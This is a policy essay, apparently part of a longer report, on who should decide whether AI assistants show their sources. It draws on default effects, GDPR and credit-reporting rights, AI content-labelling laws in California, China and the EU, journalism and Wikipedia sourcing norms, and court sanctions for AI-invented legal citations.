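There is better evidence that many people keep whatever setting they are given. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where residents were not donors unless they chose to be, and 42% became donors. A second group imagined a state where residents were donors unless they chose not to be, and 82% remained donors. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% chose to donate. The first two groups could change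 the default with almost no effort, yet the donation rate was about twice as high when being a donor was the default.

The third group's answers suggest that a default of "no" hid what many people would have chosen if they had been required to decide. If an assistant turned sources off by default, some people who would have wanted links would likewise go without them. The effect may differ in size, because the organ donation question was hypothetical and concerned a moral decision that most people rarely think about. A setting for links is much less serious, so people may find it easier to change, or they may never open the menu.

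A provider could avoid a default by making every new user choose, but a person setting up an assistant for recipes can't foresee asking it about heart medicine a year later. In practice, whoever sets the default, usually the provider or the deployer, decides for a large share of users. A company could therefore advertise user choice while keeping most of the control.

### People who have no say

A user can accept a risk to themselves, but other people also have interests in whether an answer shows its sources. If an author's licence requires credit, a user who finds names distracting cannot waive that requirement for the author. The user can choose not to read the credit, but that does not entitle them to leave it out of a text they publish.

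The people an answer describes can suffer more serious harm. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Norway in March 2025 after ChatGPT produced a false statement that a user had murdered two of his children and tried to kill the third. He saw the statement and could object to it. If a neighbour had asked instead, with sources switched off, the neighbour would have had no quick way to see that nothing supported the accusation, and the man would not have known about it.

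Users may also forward answers to people who never chose to do without sources. Suppose the aspirin user hides the links, finds the advice helpful and sends it to a brother who takes coated aspirin. The brother has less information than the user had, because he can't open the panel or ask the assistant a follow-up question in the same conversation.

### A legal right to ask

In some cases the law already lets people ask where information came from. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets people ask an organisation whether it is processing personal data about them and obtain a copy. If the organisation got the data from somewhere else, Article 15(1)(g) also entitles them to "any available information as to their source". This right belongs to the person the data describe, who may not be the assistant's user. A surgeon could use it to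 ask where a company got information about a lawsuit, but the aspirin user could not use it to find the source of the timing claim.

This right has been hard to apply to language models. In April 2024 noyb filed a complaint in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. noyb objected that OpenAI could neither correct the date nor say where the data came from. According to the case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian regulator tried to broker a settlement, and in June OpenAI sent the complainant a reply that noyb considered incomplete. The regulator had warned that the case might go to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment, and in September it decided that the case was not Austria's alone. The Irish regulator passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. In December 2025 noyb still listed it as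 pending and had recorded no further step. The Norwegian complaint, which also moved to Ireland, was still pending about 20 months after noyb filed it.

Another case was resolved without a ruling. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) concerns a person who wrote to OpenAI in June 2023 asking, among other things, for the names of the third parties that had supplied it with data about the person. Dissatisfied with the response, the person complained to the Dutch regulator, which sent the case to Ireland. In October 2024 OpenAI provided a copy of the personal data it held and explained that it uses information publicly available on the internet.

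The person objected that the system still did not make their data easily accessible. OpenAI replied that its training data does not link information to particular identities and has no index, like a search engine's, for finding what relates to a given person. It had searched for the person's email address and found no instance of it, but acknowledged that searching for a specific identifier would not find everything about them. It also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. The Data Protection Commission asked the person to say if they were still dissatisfied, received no reply, and treated the complaint as resolved.

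The outcome left open how much work a company must do to provide "available" information. A company that never organised its training data by person can argue that it has no further information to give. The GDPR's preamble gives this argument some support, because it accepts general information when a company has used various sources and cannot give the origin. But a company can index its training data, as the Allen Institute for AI did for OLMoTrace. A similar tool could find pages containing a person's name, although someone would still have to separate people who share a name.

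The right should work better when an assistant retrieves documents. If it fetched a court record before describing the surgeon, the company could identify that page, provided it had logged the retrieval.

American law gives people a firmer right over their credit files, the records that credit bureaus keep about their borrowing and repayments. Under section 609 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a person can ask a bureau for the information in their file and its sources. A bureau can usually comply easily because lenders send it data about identified borrowers, and it knows which lender sent what. The right is also useful because a person can dispute an entry, and the bureau must then normally investigate within 30 days and delete what it cannot verify.

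The main exception to the right to learn sources covers investigative consumer reports, in which someone interviews a person's neighbours, friends or colleagues about that person's character or way of life. A bureau need not name sources that it used only for such a report, although a person who sues under the Act can obtain them through the court. The exception protects individual sources who may have reasons not to be named. Bureaus may also leave credit scores and other predictions out of this disclosure, though a separate provision of the Act covers scores. An AI answer can likewise combine facts that someone supplied with conclusions that the system drew from them, such as the lunch claim. A list of suppliers would explain only the facts.

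Both laws rely on the person asking, so they have the same weakness as user choice. People can't ask about a statement they have never seen. Credit bureaus at least keep a file that a person can request at any time, but an assistant may write a new description of someone for every user who asks.

### Choosing a label but not removing the record

Two laws have given users a choice about AI-origin labels while requiring a less visible record. They show how a law can separate what a user sees from what a company must keep, although neither concerns evidence for claims.

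California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, passed in 2024 and took effect on 2 August 2026. The original wording, which appears in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, required large providers to let users add a visible label to images, video and audio that the providers' systems had made or altered. Whatever the user chose, the provider had to put a hidden mark in content its system created, recording the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The law counted makers of text generators as providers, but TechInformed reports that its duties did not apply to text, so a written answer about aspirin needed neither a label nor a mark.

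The user's option lasted less than two months, until an amending law, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026 and deleted it (enacted text published by the news organisation CalMatters, 2026). Providers may still offer visible labels but no longer have to. The Act still requires the hidden mark, which must now also show whether the system created or altered the content. According to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the amendment also extended the Act to providers with fewer than a million monthly users.

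The reason for the change resembles the implied truth effect. The bill's author warned, in a statement included in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), that visible labels "create a binary signal implying that unlabeled content is authentic". Leaving the label to users probably worsens this problem, because someone who wants to deceive others will decline it. SB 942 gave the choice to the "user" making the image, not to the people the label was meant to inform.

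SB 1000 gives the audience more control. Each provider must offer a free tool, either its own or another company's, that lets anyone upload a file or enter a web address to check for the provider's mark. But people must first be suspicious enough to check, and they may have to try several companies' tools, since each provider only has to cover content from its own system.

China's labelling measures, which four government agencies issued on 7 March 2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a visible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that might confuse the public. Article 9, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), lets a user ask for content without that label, and the provider may agree or refuse. Before agreeing, the provider must set out the user's own labelling duties in the user agreement, and it must keep logs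 for at least six months. The Chinese text, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), specifies that these logs include information about who received the content, which the English translation omits.

The exemption does not cover publication. In questions and answers issued with the measures, the Cyberspace Administration explains that users who receive unlabelled content must declare that AI made it and add a visible label before they publish it. The hidden mark stays in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it. The agency does not require a hidden mark within the text itself, because it considers this technically difficult. A paragraph copied into a message may therefore lose the mark, and only the provider's log would show where it came from.

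Companies also make money from the option. According to OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), Dreamina, an image and video service owned by ByteDance, lets paying customers, but not free users, get output without a visible watermark. Another ByteDance service, Dramart, directs users to a watermark-free option and explains the legal requirements. OCPL also notes that taking a screenshot can remove the metadata, and that sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove visible watermarks. A user who intends to mislead people can therefore avoid Article 9's conditions by having the labels removed in these ways instead of making a request.

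This kind of rule suits honest users better, and most people who hide an assistant's links are probably honest and want less on the screen. An assistant could let them hide the links but keep the sources attached to the answer, and show the links again when they copy or forward it. The brother with coated tablets could then open the FDA paper, even though the user had never wanted to see it. Hiding the links would be harder to justify for a claim about a named person, because the claim can do harm while the user is its only reader. A patient who reads a false accusation against a surgeon may cancel an operation without telling anyone why.

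## Who decides in newsrooms and in courts?

In journalism and law, the writer chooses which sources to cite, but professional rules limit that choice and someone other than the reader can overrule it. Newspaper readers don't have to request attribution, and judges don't have to ask lawyers which earlier case an argument relies on. This protects readers who would never think to ask. But the arrangement developed for human writers, and parts of it depend on things an AI assistant doesn't have.

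### When a news story needs a source

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, requires attribution for facts that someone could dispute and that its own staff did not witness, gather or confirm, according to its *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*. A reporter who watches a bridge collapse can report the collapse without attribution. If the police later say that a lorry hit the bridge, the reporter has to attribute that claim to them until AP confirms it. Under an earlier edition of *Section 3*, the accuracy chapter of the BBC's editorial guidelines, programme makers should also attribute material they did not gather themselves.

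Journalists disagree about how much sourcing readers need to see. Poynter (2003), an American journalism institute, set out a range of opinions. The strictest is that reporters must attribute everything to a named source unless they saw it themselves or it is established knowledge. A more relaxed view is that too much attribution clutters a story, so reporters should verify everything and tell the editor every source, but name a source in print only when readers need to know it. Even then, the editor can find out where each claim came from.

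An AI assistant can't use the eyewitness exemption, because it hasn't seen anything happen. A deployer has a similar exemption when its assistant describes the deployer's own business, such as a pharmacy's opening hours. The exemption for established knowledge is harder to apply to an assistant. A newspaper knows roughly who reads it, so a medical weekly might state without a source that taking aspirin and ibuprofen together raises the risk of ulcers, while a local paper would probably credit a doctor. An assistant answers both pharmacists and people with back pain, and it often doesn't know which of them is asking.

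### Sources that only the editor knows

Reporters sometimes get important information from people who would lose their jobs, or worse, if readers learned their names. AP (2024) lets reporters use such material only under three conditions:

- The material is factual and the story needs it. Opinion and speculation don't qualify.
- AP can't get the information without promising anonymity.
- The source is reliable and well placed to know it directly.

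The reporter can't decide alone that a source meets these conditions. A news manager must learn who the source is, check the material and approve its use before the story goes to the desk. Both the manager and the reporter must keep the source's name secret.

Other newsrooms also pass the decision to more senior staff. Under Reuters' *Standards & Values*, a source's agreement is with the agency, not the reporter, so a supervisor with legitimate editorial grounds can ask who the source is. A story that relies on a single anonymous source needs special authorisation. According to The Trust Project's *British Broadcasting Corporation*, the BBC's director of editorial policy weighs serious allegations from anonymous sources, and the audience must be able to tell that the allegation comes from a source, not the BBC. *Best Practices*, a guide to anonymous sourcing, warns that a promise to a source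 can be a binding contract and advises reporters never to promise permanent secrecy without clearance from their most senior editor.

Readers who don't learn a source's name still get some help in judging the claim. AP wants stories to describe the source as specifically as the source will allow and, where relevant, to give the source's motive for talking. When *The New York Times* published an anonymous essay by a senior official in the first Trump administration, it told readers that it knew the author's identity, according to *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports*.

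The same approach would suit the pharmacy chain whose assistant takes its timing advice from a confidential staff handbook. The assistant could tell the user that the advice comes from the chain's internal guidance for pharmacists, and a manager could hold the page reference. But AP's second condition would usually stop the chain from relying on the handbook alone. The FDA publishes the same advice, so the assistant should link to the FDA's version.

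*Anonymous Sources*, a historical review of a century of textbooks, trade coverage and ethics codes, found that journalists once scorned unnamed sources and gradually came to accept them. Norms for using them became firm only in the late 2000s, after a series of scandals.

### Wikipedia's test

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and no news manager has to approve a sentence before publication. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires a citation for every quotation and for any material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. Whoever adds or restores the material has to supply the source. Under another Wikipedia policy, the statement that Paris is the capital of France needs no citation, because nobody is likely to object to it and everyone knows that sources exist. The rule is stricter for contentious claims about living people, which editors should remove immediately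 if unsourced.

This test handles common knowledge better than the two questions that Shaier and colleagues proposed, which would require a citation for the fact that the president is not a penguin. It also covers the ulcer claim, since a patient who had never heard of the risk might well question it. The lunch claim is less clear, because Wikipedia bars conclusions that no source states but allows routine calculations, such as counting the hours from eight o'clock to noon. Even so, a reader who knew about coated aspirin would challenge the claim.

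When someone challenges a claim on Wikipedia, everyone who reads the article afterwards sees the added source or the corrected sentence. If the aspirin user asks an assistant to justify the lunch claim, the next user gets a newly written answer that may repeat it. A provider could come closer to Wikipedia's rule by recording which kinds of claims users question and then showing sources for those by default. This would still miss plausible errors that nobody questions. An assistant's answer usually has only one reader, while a Wikipedia article about a common medicine has thousands, probably including a few pharmacists who could notice such errors.

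### Why lawyers cite cases and sign their names

Courts in England and the United States generally follow earlier decisions by higher courts, so a legal argument is largely a claim about what those courts decided. The judge and the opposing lawyer can't assess it without reading the decisions, and a lawyer who wants to win has little reason to mention unfavourable ones. Model Rule 3.3, which the American Bar Association wrote and the states have adopted in varying forms, therefore requires lawyers to tell the court about any decision from the controlling jurisdiction that they know directly contradicts their client's position, if the other side hasn't mentioned it. The rule also bars lawyers from knowingly making false statements of law and requires them to correct any important false statements they have already made.

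A similar duty would improve the aspirin answer. Suppose the assistant had opened both the FDA paper, which permits the combination at the right times, and the Patient.info page, which advises against it. Today the assistant could cite only the FDA paper, and every link would be accurate. Under a rule like 3.3, it would have to mention the Patient.info page too. The duty would cover only pages the assistant had fetched, so an inspector could check compliance from a log.

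In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes a named person responsible for each filing. A lawyer must sign it, or the party must if they have no lawyer. Whoever presents the filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law supports its legal arguments or that the arguments make a serious case for changing the law. A judge can penalise a breach and will normally hold the lawyer's firm jointly responsible.

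English lawyers must not mislead the court or put forward arguments that nobody could properly make. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper from the body that advises on civil courts in England and Wales, lists the possible consequences of presenting false material. The judge can criticise the lawyer publicly, make the lawyer pay costs, strike out the case, or refer the lawyer to a regulator or the police. The most serious cases can lead to contempt proceedings.

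### Cases that never existed

In June 2023 Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. The lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them, asked ChatGPT for the opinions, and filed the text it invented. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", which echoes the wording of Rule 11.

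The leading English judgment is the Divisional Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, Frederick Ayinde's lawyers had cited five fake authorities. Regan (2025), in *The insider*, points out that nobody gave an accepted explanation of where they came from. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research by the client, who had used AI tools. The court decided not to start contempt proceedings against the two lawyers responsible. But New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the court also said law firm partners and the heads of barristers' chambers must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties when using AI, and that in future cases it will ask whether they did.

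Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, built the database to find out how common such cases are. It contained 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly figures fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider the total large. The decline may be smaller than it looks, because the latest figures will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions, and a ruling can come months after the filing it concerns. The database also can't show how often AI-assisted filings go wrong, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are.

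British counts are much lower. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

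Lawyers can now pick up a false citation without deliberately using a chatbot. One senior Crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, and two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" in a 2026 judgment. According to a Guardian article quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the reference came from an AI answer shown during an internet search. Specialist products can fail too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that use retrieval. Those systems are now out of date, but in April 2026 a US appeals court, dealing with errors by a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a product sold to law firms, warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted companies.

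The penalties vary with what the lawyer does after someone spots the mistake. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, describes two appeals court decisions from 2026. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she or he had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also said that prompt disclosure and an apology might have reduced the penalty. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two of them. The third had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

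Courts can do all this without knowing what caused the error. Vaquill examined the 587 American entries in Charlotin's database that involved lawyers, and in 466 of them the record didn't identify the AI tool. A fake case comes from some mixture of training data and chance that nobody could reconstruct. A judge only has to look for a supporting source and, if none turns up, check who signed the filing.

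However, a case's existence is the easiest thing to check. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware brief in which a lawyer had used AI without checking the citations. After the other side complained of invented quotations, the lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The links now worked, but citation precision was still poor because the cases didn't support the claims. An Oregon court rejected a similar correction, in which lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support.

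### Disclosing AI use or vouching for the sources

When fake cases began to appear, many American courts responded by requiring an AI-origin label. Since September 2024, anyone who uses generative AI to write a brief for the federal court for the Northern District of Texas has had to disclose it on the first page. A magistrate judge in Pennsylvania also requires lawyers to identify the tool and the passages it wrote, and to certify that they have verified every citation.

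Several local courts in Florida had adopted their own rules on disclosing AI use, but the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) replaced them from 15 June with a single statewide duty. Everyone who signs a filing, including people without lawyers, now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Local courts may no longer require people to disclose AI use or separately certify accuracy. Penalties for breaching the duty range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

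Florida's signers vouch for the general merits of a filing only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but the new clause on authorities has no such qualification. Read literally, it makes signers responsible even for a fake case they honestly believed was real. The clause covers only legal authorities, though, so it would not apply to police testimony invented by ChatGPT, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A Florida lawyer who filed such testimony would answer under the older, weaker duty to have good grounds for the document, or under other conduct rules.

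England is likely to treat lawyers much as Florida does. In its consultation paper, the Civil Justice Council argued that if a document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it, the court doesn't need to know whether AI helped to write it. The Council added that AI is becoming so common in legal software that people may soon struggle to say when they have used it. In its final report in October, it kept this position for lawyers' written arguments and rejected a general duty to name the tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use in court documents*.

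The council recommended a different rule for ordinary witnesses, who would declare that AI has not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) quotes the aim as ensuring "that the evidence is given in their own words". A court can check a legal argument against the cases it cites, whether or not AI wrote it, but a witness's account often has no source except the witness's memory, so its value depends on who produced it. Bot Mutiny describes how a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a statement that would make a judge weep. Even if every fact in the statement had been true, the court would have learned little from it about how the mother felt.

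The lawyer's filing is the better model for most questions people ask an assistant. The aspirin user already knows that a machine wrote the answer and needs to know whether the FDA paper supports it.

### Who chooses, who overrules and who answers

| | Who chooses the sources | Who can overrule the choice | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| News story | The reporter | An editor or news manager, before publication | The news organisation and its editor-in-chief |
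| Court filing | The lawyer who drafts it | A supervising lawyer beforehand, a judge afterwards | The person who signs, and often their firm |
| AI assistant's answer | The model and the provider's software | The provider or deployer, mostly through general settings | Nobody signs it |

Newsrooms and courts both give writers a good deal of freedom over what to cite. Journalism codes don't list which sentences in a story need a source, and courts don't tell lawyers which of 20 helpful cases to cite. Each profession does set minimum rules, such as the ban on fictitious authorities or the requirement that an editor know who an anonymous source is. If a writer breaks one of these rules, a particular person has to explain why.

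An assistant already has the first part of this arrangement, since the model uses its judgement case by case. Provider guidelines such as the Model Spec resemble a profession's minimum standards, but each company writes its own and can change them at any time. A newspaper can also rewrite its code, but it is subject to libel law and competes with papers whose reporters are willing to expose its mistakes.

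### Where the comparison fails

A lawyer suspended for six months loses income and reputation, and other lawyers who hear about it have a reason to check their citations. An AI assistant has no licence to lose, and fining a model would have no effect, so any deterrent has to fall on a company or a person. Suspension also keeps an unreliable writer away from the court, and that purpose applies to AI systems too. A regulator or provider could withdraw a faulty model, or stop it from answering questions about medicines until someone fixes the problem.

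People who represent themselves in court have no licence, which makes them in some ways closer to an AI assistant than lawyers are. They account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted, and lawyers account for 587. This doesn't prove that licences prevent fake citations, since people without lawyers may rely on AI more and have less access to legal databases. But it fits the council's observation that judges can rely on lawyers' professional duties, which people representing themselves don't have. Florida gave both groups the same duty and penalises the filing, for example by striking it out, which works even if the writer has no career at stake.

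Courts also have two readers whose job is to find mistakes: the opposing lawyer, who wants to discredit the filing, and the judge, who has to rule on it. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer who had filed false AI citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them. The aspirin user has no opponent checking the links, and someone who did find the warning about coated tablets would earn nothing by reporting it. A regulator could similarly make providers pay the costs of outside auditors who find serious faults.

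An AI assistant may also give too many answers for people to check the sources for each one, just as a newspaper that published a million stories a day could not have an editor read them all. If an assistant gives a million answers a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one's sources, the work would take about 33,000 hours a day, or more than 4,000 people working eight-hour days.

### Can a company take the editor's place?

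Editors don't personally check everything they are responsible for. Under the BBC's guidelines, the Director-General is editor-in-chief and ultimately responsible for all of the BBC's editorial content, which is more than one person could read. Similarly, the provider of an AI assistant can be responsible for all of its answers even though there are too many to check.

Some organisations already assign responsibility for AI in this way. The BBC's current *Section 3* requires a senior editorial figure to be responsible and accountable for overseeing any AI the broadcaster deploys. Garfield Law, an English firm that uses AI to produce simple court documents, had to designate human solicitors who remain accountable for professional standards, according to the Civil Justice Council. The EU's AI Act also recognises editorial responsibility in an exemption from one of its labelling duties. The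 duty that *Ayinde* places on the heads of firms and chambers concerns training and supervision and doesn't require anyone to reread every document, so a provider could adopt it fairly easily.

A provider could do several of an editor's jobs at scale. It could set the minimum by requiring a source for all advice about medicines. It could screen answers before anyone sees them, as Google seems to do with AI Overviews. It could also have people check a random sample. At two minutes per answer, four or five people could review 1,000 answers a day, and if 5% had faulty sources, the estimate would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Sampling measures how often the assistant fails, but a given wrong answer would have only a one in 1,000 chance of reaching a reviewer, so the person with coated tablets would depend mainly on the minimum and the screening.

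The deployer is often better placed than the provider to act as editor. A pharmacy chain, for example, knows its subject, employs pharmacists who could approve a list of sites, and can see which questions customers ask. Its relationship to the provider would be roughly like the BBC's to a news agency. Under the earlier edition of its accuracy guidelines, the BBC should normally rely on an agency report only if the agency is reputable or a BBC journalist can substantiate the story. Likewise, the chain could use a provider's answers after testing them and remain responsible for what it tells customers. People who use a general chatbot have no such deployer between them and the provider, so only the provider could act as editor.

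AP requires a news manager to know who the source is. Neither company could always meet that rule, because nobody at either one can say where the model learned the ulcer claim. A news manager who didn't know the source would refuse to run the claim until the reporter confirmed it elsewhere. An assistant that searched for a source by default would come close to that standard.

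## Do the EU AI Act's transparency rules require sources?

The transparency rules in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, don't require an assistant to tell readers which document a claim is based on. In certain cases, they do require labels showing that content came from AI. Most of these rules are in Article 50. Other articles cover instructions, records, training data and explanations. Some of them come closer to requiring sources, but the information mostly goes to companies, regulators and copyright holders.

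### What Article 50 requires

Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* gives the current wording, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets it. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

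Under Article 50(1), providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission expects one prominent notice before the first exchange to be enough in most cases. Reminders are likely to be needed where people are easier to mislead, such as when they ask for health, legal or financial advice. An assistant must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks what it is. But Article 50 would not require it to answer if the aspirin user asked, "What is your source?"

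Article 50(2) requires providers to add a machine-readable mark to the audio, images, video and text their systems generate, and to make sure people can detect it. Providers could use provenance methods such as C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed history to a file, but the European Commission says they don't have to keep a full record of where content came from or how it changed.

The rule requires a mark on summaries, but not on spelling corrections, translations or output that merely reproduces existing content. An assistant's paraphrase of the FDA's paragraph on coated aspirin would therefore need a mark, but a word-for-word copy would not.

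Article 50(3) covers systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to infer people's emotions or sort them into categories. It does not apply to written answers.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that AI made or altered a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video that resembles something real and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest.

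According to the guidelines, text counts as published only if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it. The Commission's examples of text that needs no label include a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user. Public health is a matter of public interest, so a pharmacy chain that posted an AI-written article about aspirin and ibuprofen on its website would normally have to label it. If the chain's chatbot gave a customer the same advice in a private chat, Article 50(4) would not apply. It also would not apply if the customer forwarded the advice to a brother, because the Act's duties for deployers do not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

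Article 50(5) requires all these notices to be clear and to reach people no later than their first contact with the system or content.

### The exemption for editors

A deployer doesn't have to label published text if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission's guidance on Article 50 comes closest to requiring anyone to check sources where it explains this exemption. A reviewer must know the subject and, at a minimum, check the facts. An editor must have the power to reject the text on substantive grounds, including the trustworthiness of its sources.

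Neither a spelling check nor a review by another AI system qualifies. If AI substantially changes the text after the editor has approved it, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher should also publish who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

A pharmacist who read the FDA paper would probably notice that the pharmacy chain's article lacks the warning about coated tablets. The chain could then correct the article and publish it without a label. It could also skip the review, publish the uncorrected advice and add a label. Article 50 allows either, and neither version has to link to the FDA paper. A missing label doesn't reliably show that someone checked the facts, because text that a person wrote without checking anything has no label either.

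### An assistant that complies without naming a source

An assistant that answers the question about aspirin and ibuprofen from memory, giving all four claims and no links, can still meet every duty in Article 50.

| Duty | What the assistant's provider or deployer has to do |
|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Show a notice at the start, and probably reminders because the question is about health |
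| Mark AI-generated text | Add a hidden watermark and offer a way to detect it |
| Disclose emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Nothing, because the assistant does neither |
| Label deepfakes and published text | Nothing, because only the user sees the answer |

Even the watermark may not be required. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that under the EU's code of practice for these duties, providers have to watermark free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 150 words in English. An assistant could easily fit the four claims into fewer, and the user would then get only a notice about AI.

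### Articles that come closer

Four other articles deal with information about how a system works or what it learned from. Three of them concern high-risk systems, which fall into two main groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A general assistant doesn't become high-risk because someone asks it about ibuprofen, though a product sold to give patients medical advice might count as a medical device.

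In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. According to the National Law Review, the law took effect on 27 July, six days before many of those duties would have begun.

| Article | Who gets the information | What they get | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Instructions for use | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
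| 12 | Mainly providers, deployers and regulators | Automatic logs from high-risk systems | The same dates as Article 13 |
| 53(1)(d) | The public, especially copyright holders | A summary of a model's training content | Since 2 August 2025 |
| 86 | People affected by certain high-risk decisions | An explanation from the deployer | Originally 2 August 2026 |

Article 13 requires instructions that explain to a deployer what a system is for, how accurate it is and what could make it fail. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, they must also describe any features that help explain its output and, when appropriate, give relevant information about its training data. If a hospital bought a high-risk system to advise on drug interactions, its staff could learn from the instructions that the system performs badly on coated tablets. But the instructions would not go to the patient or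 show which document a particular answer relied on.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and let the provider and deployer monitor the system, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. This general wording doesn't specifically require a copy of every page an assistant fetched. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the logs companies typically keep, such as inputs, outputs and model versions, are not enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check what.

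The aspirin user could read only one of the four today, the summary of training content. Article 53(1)(d) requires this summary from providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers must describe the public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data they used. They must also list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

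The duty mainly serves people who want to protect their rights. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, write that the duty's stated aim is to make training data more transparent and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. A publisher could look for its website in the list and ask a lawyer what to do next. The list doesn't connect any website to a particular answer, so it wouldn't help the aspirin user.

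Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation only of a decision. The right applies if the decision relies on the output of an Annex III system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 86* then requires the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article excludes systems used in critical infrastructure.

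A person refused a loan could use this right to ask the bank how its AI system had affected the refusal. The bank might mention a missed payment, but Article 86 doesn't expressly require it to say who reported it. American law, by contrast, generally requires a credit bureau to reveal its sources on request. The aspirin user can't use Article 86, because they decided for themselves to take the ibuprofen after reading some advice.

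BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know the reasons for it. AlgoSoc is less optimistic about the right's practical effect because the right covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with a similar one in the GDPR. It is also unclear when the right takes effect. Its original start date has passed, but the Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III until December 2027.

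### The Code of Practice

The EU published its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. The first section covers how providers should mark content and make the marks detectable, and the second covers how deployers should label deepfakes and published text, with an optional EU icon. The code is voluntary and, according to the European Commission, imposes no duties beyond those in the Act, so a company that signs it does not promise to show sources.

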